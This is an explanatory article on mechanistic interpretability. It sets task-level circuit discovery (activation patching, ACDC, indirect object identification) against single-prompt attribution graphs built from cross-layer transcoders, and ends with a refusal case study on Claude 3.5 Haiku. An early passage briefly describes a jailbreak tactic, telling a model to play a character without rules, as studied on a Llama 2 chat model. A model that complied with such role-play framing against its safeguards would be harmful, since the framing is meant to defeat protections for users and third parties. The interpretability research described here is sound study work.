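# Attribution graphs for single prompts as an alternative to task-level circuit analysis of safety behaviours

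## How circuits are found for a whole task, and why the task must be narrow

Circuit analysis explains a language model's behaviour by identifying the internal components that produce it. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn trained neural networks back into algorithms a person can follow. Usually, a researcher picks one task, writes many prompts that call for it, and looks for the components that have a large effect on the answer, on average, across those prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented an alternative developed at the AI company Anthropic, called the attribution graph, which traces how a model computed one output token on one prompt.

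The choice between a whole task and a single prompt matters for safety research because the behaviours of most concern are unlike textbook tasks. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, usually because its developers trained it to decline requests of that kind. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway, for instance by telling it to play a character who has no rules. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried this among other tactics on a Llama 2 chat model in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. A hallucination is a fluent but false or baseless statement that the model presents as fact.

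### Tokens, layers and circuits

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. To write a paragraph, the model runs one pass per token, adding each new token to the input for the next pass. A pass produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called its logit. The probability of a token with logit z is exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' logits. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits, and circuit researchers use this fact constantly.

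Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer holds a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer in turn adds to this vector. An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads, each of which computes how strongly to attend to each position so far, then copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the residual stream at the final position. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in several of the best-known circuit studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

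Each component adds its output to the stream, so the input to any later component is a sum of the earlier outputs. One can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a set of these nodes and edges that produces some behaviour.

### The procedure, worked on one example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind a task they called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They picked this task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple rule solves it: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

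The next step is to create two sets of prompts, one normal and one corrupted. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random single-token names, places and objects. Each normal prompt has a corrupted partner from the same template, with three unrelated names replacing Mary, John and the second John, so that the sentence is still grammatical but no longer has a correct answer.

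The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Once the researcher has the prompts and a score, the next step is activation patching. An activation is what a component outputs during a forward pass. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the technique as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, gives a small example. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The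 Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome", but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the information was somewhere else. Circuit studies often patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the normal one, and count a component as important if the model then does worse at giving the right answer.

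One patch on one pair of prompts is thin evidence, so the researcher averages. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, write the importance of an edge e as

importance(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ [ L(q with e patched) − L(q) ]

where the sum runs over the prompts q in the dataset D and L is the score. An edge that supports the right answer gets a large negative value. The averaging also dilutes edges that happen to score high on only a few prompts. What remains is to keep the components with large effects and discard the others.

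Wang and colleagues did this by hand, working backwards from the logits. They used a refinement they named path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other effects alone. They found three heads late in the network that directly raise the right name's logit. These "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. To learn why the name movers attend to Mary and hardly at all to John, the researchers used path patching again and found four "S-inhibition" heads, which turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Heads earlier in the network detect that John has occurred twice. The complete circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. A few heads push against the right answer, and eight "backup" heads take over the copying only when the researchers disable the regular name movers. With all the regular name movers disabled,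 the logit difference fell by only 5%.

As a last step, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the corrupted prompts, so that only the circuit still carried information about which name was which. The remaining model scored 0.46 below the full one, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance. In a further test, every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference. But another test, a deliberate search, found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 out of 3.56, so the circuit leaves out components that the model can use for the task. All of these tests also left the MLP layers intact, although the model cannot do the task when all of them after the first are removed. The 87% is a good result for an account of the attention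 heads on these 15 templates, but it does not mean that the circuit explains 87% of how GPT-2 handles names.

### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that several research groups had broadly followed to find circuits. First, the researcher chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a score. Second, they decide how finely to divide the model into a graph. The third step, which the paper automates, is to patch repeatedly until only the necessary connections are left.

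The ACDC algorithm starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output towards the input. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value each carries with the value from the corrupted run. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. It measures the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the dataset. One trial used a task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), in which the model should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

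A researcher still had to supply the behaviour, the normal prompts, the corrupted prompts, the level of detail and the threshold, and then work out what the surviving components were doing. Conmy and colleagues report that their results varied strongly with the corrupted prompts and the score, and that the algorithm found the heads that work against the right answer only when the threshold was very small. Later methods replace the one-by-one patching with gradients, which estimate the effect of all edges at once. The search then takes much less compute, but a researcher must still supply the same inputs.

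### What the procedure demands of a task

It is possible to read off from these steps what sort of behaviour will go through them.

The score subtracts a wrong answer from a right one, so the researcher has to know the right answer to every prompt in advance. The score also comes from a single forward pass, which restricts the answer to one token, or to a contrast between two tokens or two small sets of tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) includes expected outputs in its definition of a task, along with inputs and a continuous measure of performance. The form of the answer still governed the choice of score in late 2026. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), tasks that contrast two tokens, such as "he" and "she", can use both standard measures in their basic form, while greater-than tasks need a specially aggregated measure because they have many acceptable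 answers.

Patching also requires closely matched prompts, because it carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point in the network. If the prompts differ only in one name, the patch tests the effect of that name, but if they also differ in topic, tone and length, it tests all of those together. The third token of one prompt may also have no counterpart in the other. Even with templated sentences, Wang and colleagues averaged activations only within a template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

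Averaging also assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. If the model uses one mechanism for half of them and another for the rest, the procedure still returns a single circuit, and the final test may well miss the problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for each task was useless for the other. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture recovered 92% of the performance on addition, the same as the specialised circuit, and 70% on the boxes, slightly more than the specialised one. A circuit can therefore score highly even when the model uses two different mechanisms for the prompts in the dataset. The results also suggest that this happens within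 ordinary tasks, since circuits transferred in both directions between only 43 of 136 pairs of variants of a task.

A task is narrow when it meets all these demands. Hanna and colleagues give the fullest published statement of them in an appendix. A task should have clearly delimited correct and incorrect answers, need only one forward pass, and be something the model can do, or at least does consistently. Each prompt should have a corrupted counterpart of the same length that differs in one or two tokens and has a different correct answer, and the score should be continuous so that it can show small shifts. Their example is factual recall, with "Paris is the capital of" paired with "Rome is the capital of". They consider even "Paris is in" less suitable because it doesn't make clear which fact the model should retrieve. They add that a complex task, such as judging whether one sentence follows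 from another, could require different circuits for different questions, so there may be no single circuit to find.

Others give practical reasons for keeping the task narrow. Conmy and colleagues advise choosing a clearly defined behaviour because a vague one yields a mix of circuits, which is harder to interpret. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to indirect object identification partly because its one-token answer is easy to score and its template varies in controlled ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) criticises this practice under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability". It argues that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study, that this gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be, and that attempts to find arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

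The task must be narrow because of how the method works, and a model's handling of a broad behaviour may still have structure. Parts of the requirement can be relaxed. Hanna and colleagues allow that when performance is hard to quantify but matched prompts are available, one can measure the KL divergence between output distributions instead of using a right answer, though the result is less targeted and harder to interpret. It is more difficult to do without matched prompts.

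### "Avoid toxic output" as a task

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit a chat model uses to avoid toxic output, such as insults, slurs and threats. This is difficult because toxicity is a property of a stretch of text, and often depends on the context. After "The new neighbours are", almost any next token is harmless in itself but could begin a vicious sentence, so no single token is the right answer. Acceptable responses also differ in kind, since the model can avoid abuse by replying politely, changing the subject or refusing.

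Matched prompts are no easier to find. "You are a worthless" could be corrupted to "You are a wonderful", which has the same layout, but the swap changes the sentiment of the sentence and the range of nouns that could follow. A patch would transfer those differences along with anything related to toxicity. A deeper problem is that the corrupted prompt should have a *different* correct answer from the normal one, but here the correct behaviour on both is to stay civil. Prompts from real conversations would be worse, since their lengths and structures differ and their positions do not line up.

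The most obvious score, the probability that the next token is a swear word, misses a threat made of everyday words and penalises a slur quoted in a history lesson. A classifier that rates the whole reply comes closer to what the researcher wants to measure, but every patch then requires generating a full reply, which takes many forward passes, and an early change of one word can alter everything after it. The gradient shortcuts also do not carry over directly, because the model picks discrete tokens along the way. KL divergence avoids the need for a right answer, as before, but applied to the "worthless" and "wonderful" pair it would return the circuit for everything that depends on that adjective.

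Averaging would then pool prompts that may have little in common inside the model. Recognising a slur, noticing that a question is a veiled threat and choosing a milder synonym could all be separate mechanisms, and the mixture experiment by Rai and colleagues suggests that one circuit could cover them all and still pass the test. The test is also unreliable when the model behaves almost the same on the normal and corrupted prompts. The usual measure divides the circuit's gain over the corrupted prompts by the full model's gain, which in that case is close to zero. Wu and Barez found this problem on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On one question the model scored −0.04 normally and −0.16 on the corrupted version, so a circuit that scored 0.10 was credited with recovering 215% of the model's performance. A model that stays civil on both prompts of a pair would produce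 similarly small gaps.

A researcher can still apply task-level circuit analysis to toxicity by narrowing the task, for example by fixing the template "The customer called the waiter a" and contrasting one insult with one neutral noun. The result is a circuit for choosing a noun in that sentence, and the researcher would need a separate argument to connect that circuit to avoiding toxicity.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, studied toxicity anyway. Their model, GPT-2 small, was not trained to avoid toxic text, so they targeted the production of such text rather than its avoidance. Instead of matched pairs, they used posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that an automated rater had scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They represented the model as a graph with 11,611 edges and gave each edge an adjustable weight between 0 (cut)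 and 1 (intact). They then trained the weights to make the model worse at predicting the toxic posts but no worse at predicting the ordinary text, with a penalty for every cut.

Training selected 12 edges to cut. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts, as rated by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, from about 0.46 to 0.33. On the prompts that had drawn the worst continuations, toxicity fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. This is a respectable result for so small an edit, although Li and colleagues note that it does not eradicate the toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average to 0.009, but made the model's text after a toxic prompt much less coherent.

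Their figures also support the worry about scores. The training was supposed to raise the model's prediction error on toxic text, but on held-out posts the error barely moved, from 4.95 to 5.03. A second version with 84 cuts reduced the toxicity of the continuations further, to 0.28, even though its error was 4.90, slightly lower than the original model's. The token-by-token error therefore did not reliably track the toxicity of the whole text, which it was meant to stand in for.

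Li and colleagues did not claim to have found a circuit. They describe circuit discovery as a search for edges that suffice for a behaviour, which form a path from input to output. They searched instead for edges that the behaviour needs, which form a cut across that path. An engineer can use the cut to choose where to intervene, but it does not show how the model gets from a particular prompt to a particular abusive reply. Li and colleagues also do not interpret any of the 12 edges.

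## How a graph is computed for one prompt

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP layers, each of which takes part in many unrelated computations. This makes it hard to tell what any one of them is doing. An attribution graph uses much smaller units, which a person can often label by looking at the text that activates them. To get these units, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. They then used it to trace one output token on one prompt back to the input, discarded most of the resulting graph, and tested parts of what remained on the original model.

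### Learning the features

An MLP layer is made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's input and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. The usual objection to building circuits from neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

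A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. These features are easier to read than neurons, but they describe what the model represents at one point, not how an MLP layer computes one feature from another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames located before an MLP layer. Patching on one input may show that this feature activates another feature after the layer, but it does not show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one.

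Their remedy was the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. It learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input, z is the list of feature activations, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

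‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises any difference from the real layer's output. The second penalises the total activation, which drives most features to zero on any one token. λ sets the balance between the two. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and his co-authors found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

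A transcoder of this kind covers a single layer. Models often amplify the same piece of information over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer then yields a long chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path seven features long that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. They avoided such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ, the encoder computes the activations

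a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream and JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at that layer adds up contributions from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

The training loss again combines accuracy with sparsity:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

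Here y^ℓ is the true MLP output, i runs over the features at layer ℓ, and c is a constant. The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to compensate. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features.

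Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of various sizes for a small 18-layer research transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a frontier model at the time. The largest CLTs for the two models compare as follows.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training text | about 3 billion tokens | about 16 billion tokens |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
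| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The reconstruction error is roughly the share of the variation in MLP outputs that the features do not reproduce. It is nearly twice as large for Haiku, the model in which Anthropic studied refusals, jailbreaks and hallucination.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with the CLT gives a model that can be run directly. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from ordinary text and were limited to cases where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular output. The disagreement arises partly because an error at one layer alters the input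 to the next, and the errors accumulate.

The local replacement model matches the original model on one chosen prompt. To build it, the researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records its activations. At each layer and token position, the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction is added back to the reconstruction as a constant. These constants are the graph's error nodes. The researcher also holds constant the recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the recorded denominators by which the model rescales its residual stream before each layer.

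After these corrections, every activation and logit exactly matches the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the constants would make up the difference even if the CLT's features were useless. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point (here, the prompt) and diverges from it elsewhere.

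When attention and rescaling are fixed and features replace the MLP layers' nonlinear functions, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's own threshold. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much of a feature's input came from each source.

### Choosing a token and computing the edges

The researcher then picks the target token. In a running example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a single token. The graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, the active features at each position, error nodes, and the output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version that by default traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those make up 95% of the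 probability. This version can also trace back from the difference between two tokens' logits, the score that Wang and colleagues used for names.

An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. For two features, the weight is

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

with the sum running over the layers from the source's own up to the last one before the target. The vector d_{s,ℓ} is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J_ℓ adds up every linear route between them. A route may run straight along the residual stream, or it may pass through one or more attention heads, each of which multiplies the signal by its fixed attention weight and by a fixed transformation. Error nodes and prompt tokens have edges of the same form but no activation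 to multiply by, since their vectors are already at full size.

In an invented example, a source feature has an activation of 2.0, and the target is a feature in a later layer at the same token position. The weight between them is 0.6 directly along the residual stream plus 0.2 through an attention head that attends partly to its own position. (If the source were at an earlier position, it could reach the target only through attention, because the residual stream doesn't connect one position to another.) The edge is 2.0 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.6. The target has three other incoming edges, of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, the last from an error node. Its total input is 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.2. If this is above the target's threshold, its activation is also 2.2.

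Nobody can say what the 0.4 stands for. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target, so the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. The method uses no patching, and the edge values are exact within the local replacement model.

Much of this was already in a 2024 paper by Dunefsky and colleagues, and Ameisen and colleagues say they adopted its core logic. In that paper, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so the dot product is a simple kind of global weight. A similar formula covers a single attention head, with the attention pattern again fixed. To build a graph,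 Dunefsky and colleagues started from one feature, kept the sources that contributed most to it, and repeated the step on each of those. This greedy search ranks a source only by its contribution to the next node, so it can drop a source whose effect comes through many small contributions. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes, and pruning based on the whole graph.

### Influence and pruning

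With about a hundred active features per token position, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output through all possible paths.

They start by dividing the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming shares sum to 1. In the invented example, the absolute values 1.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 sum to 2.8, which gives shares of 57, 18, 11 and 14 per cent. The third edge was negative, meaning it inhibited the target, but its share would be the same if it were positive. The shares can also mislead because edges of 5.0 and −4.9 would each get a large share even though they almost cancel out.

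The shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A itself contains the one-step paths. Multiplying it by itself gives the two-step paths, each with a strength equal to the product of its shares, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because signals in the graph only ever run forwards. Suppose that the target feature in the example supplies 50 per cent of the input to the output token, and the source supplies another 10 per cent directly. If there are no other routes, the source's influence is 0.10 + 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.39. Looking only at its direct edge would have missed most of that. When a graph has several output tokens, the calculation weights each by its probability.

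Pruning then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. A second pass does the same for the edges between the remaining nodes, with a cut-off of 98%. This usually leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the two cut-offs by hand and call them arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, a node cut-off of 95% left 236 nodes, the standard 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Researchers can always lower the cut-offs until the graph fits on a page, but the smaller graph will account for less of the output.

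### Labels and supernodes

The researcher has to interpret the surviving features. For each feature, the interface shows snippets of public text that activate it and the output tokens it most promotes and suppresses. Features near the input respond to particular words and those near the output promote particular words, so both are easy to label, but the features in between take more work.

Researchers often mislabel features, even on simple tasks. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, where they could plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 possible sums. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when working only from text snippets. For example, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be much worse for refusal features,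 which have many gradations and can't be plotted this way.

Researchers then group related features into supernodes. In the "DAG" example, three features are active on "Digital", each for a different case or context of the word. Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later features. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simplified graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letter in the right place, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

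The diagrams that readers see are small selections from graphs that have already lost 90% of their nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these selections account for, because the selections leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem". There is therefore no figure comparable to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit of heads.

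### Testing the graph on the original model

The steps so far concern the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researcher changes a feature's activation in it and compares the effects on later features and on the output with what the graph implies.

Changing a CLT feature is awkward because the feature writes to many layers. Adding its vector at every layer in turn could count its effect twice, since the activity at one layer may already result from the activity at the layer before. Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values while the model runs. Later layers compute their outputs as usual, except that the attention patterns stay as they were on the unaltered prompt.

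In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA". In the addition example, "36+59=", suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the ones digit matched that of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such arithmetic.

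These tests are weaker than they look, for reasons the paper gives. With attention fixed, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because both measure the same linear effect. The tests are more informative about indirect effects. If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C and C promoting the output token, then suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but C and the token may not follow. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. Setting a feature to zero often did too little to change the prediction, so they usually set it to a negative value, which it never takes in normal operation. One supernode in the "DAG" graph had hardly any effect until they multiplied its activation by −5.

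### How accurate the graphs are

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens rather than from errors, with more weight on the influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The invented target above gets 14 per cent of its input from an error node. If every node in a chain of three got the same share from errors, completeness would be 0.86 but replacement only about 0.64, because each step loses 14 per cent of what remains.

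Ameisen and colleagues report scores for one example from the 18-layer model, which completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With the 10-million-feature CLT, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. The separate transcoders produce longer paths, which helps to explain the difference. On a question about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with them and 2.3 with the CLT.

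Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, compared the two designs on GPT-2, using similar numbers of parameters for each. CLTs again had better replacement scores, but not dramatically better. They also trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to bring the output closer to GPT-2's when all the transcoders were in place. The KL divergence between the two outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So imitating the output better does not necessarily mean that the features account for more of the computation.

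Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs of the 18-layer model against the model itself. On 20 prompts, they set each feature to zero in turn and recorded how later features changed. The Spearman correlation between the sizes of these changes and the graph's influence values was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's direct edge or activation did. The graphs are therefore fairly good at identifying which features have important effects on one another. Influence has no sign, so the researchers ignored the direction of the changes, and the correlation doesn't test whether the graph correctly shows one feature exciting another rather than suppressing it.

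The most demanding test by Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness. They made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but their normalised squared difference was already about 0.4. As the discrepancies compounded over further layers, the match in direction gradually worsened and the size of the shift could be very inaccurate. Larger CLTs did worse on size than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling causes the errors in size.

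A short chain of features in a graph has decent support, but an explanation that runs from the first layers to the last needs to be tested with its own interventions. The CLT's design may also make a graph misleading. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating one another in turn over several layers, while the CLT collapsed these interactions into features at the first layer. If the original model does work by mutual reinforcement, the CLT's simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

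### What takes the place of the dataset

To compute a graph, the researcher chooses one prompt and one target token, and uses a CLT trained on general text rather than for a particular task. These replace the curated prompts and score used in task-level circuit analysis. The calculation doesn't need a second prompt, and nobody has to know whether the target token is correct. The choice of general text still matters, because a chat model learns much of how it should refuse from fine-tuning data. The CLT for the 18-layer model was trained only on pretraining text, while the one for Haiku was also trained on fine-tuning data.

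An attribution graph explains only one next-token prediction, so a researcher studying a whole reply must pick a token that seems decisive. After the graph is calculated, the researcher must also choose the pruning cut-offs, labels, supernodes and intervention strengths. With a curated dataset, by contrast, the researcher makes most of the decisions before seeing any results.

Training the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes a lot of compute, but the same CLT can be used for every later prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the training time for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training one with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours, or 160 days.

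Most users don't have to train transcoders themselves, because others have published trained ones. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced the circuit-tracer library, which two members of its fellowship programme wrote. A free interface on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, lets people make graphs without writing code. Users had made over 7,000 graphs there by the time of the replication report by Lindsey and colleagues. The first release covered models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion. Most of these are per-layer transcoders. CLTs are available only for Gemma 2 (2 billion), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion), so outside researchers who study another listed model have to accept longer paths and, probably, more influence from error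 nodes.

### Neurons instead of transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues noted that the later steps would also work on the model's own neurons. This would remove the need to train a transcoder, and there would be no reconstruction error as long as the graph included every neuron, since an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. But when they made the neurons sparse by setting activations below a threshold to zero, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons at every threshold they tried.

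Later evidence is more favourable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through them. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons could control the model's behaviour. They also traced questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the agreement test is a traditional narrow task and controlling an answer is easier than accounting for most of the computation behind it.

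Another argument against using neurons was that they are hard to interpret, but researchers have begun to question that too. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A month earlier, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had gone further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated, from a preliminary audit of the open Chinese model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of poles have one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work a real advance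 but cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 transcoder paper, objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. This second doubt matters for attribution graphs because a label that fits a neuron's main function may be right on nearly all text and still be wrong on the one prompt the researcher is trying to explain.

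## A refusal that depends on an inference

Some requests are harmful only because of a fact they do not mention. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses one such request. The paper is the companion to *Circuit Tracing* and consists mostly of case studies.

Haiku declined the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia", because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either product alone. No word in the request refers to danger, so a filter for alarming words would let it through. The refusal must depend on something Haiku learned about the combination.

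### Why the graph starts from "I"

Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the first "I", which they consider a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. An advertisement would normally open with a slogan or a product name, so on this prompt the choice between "I" and any other first token is close to the choice between refusing and complying.

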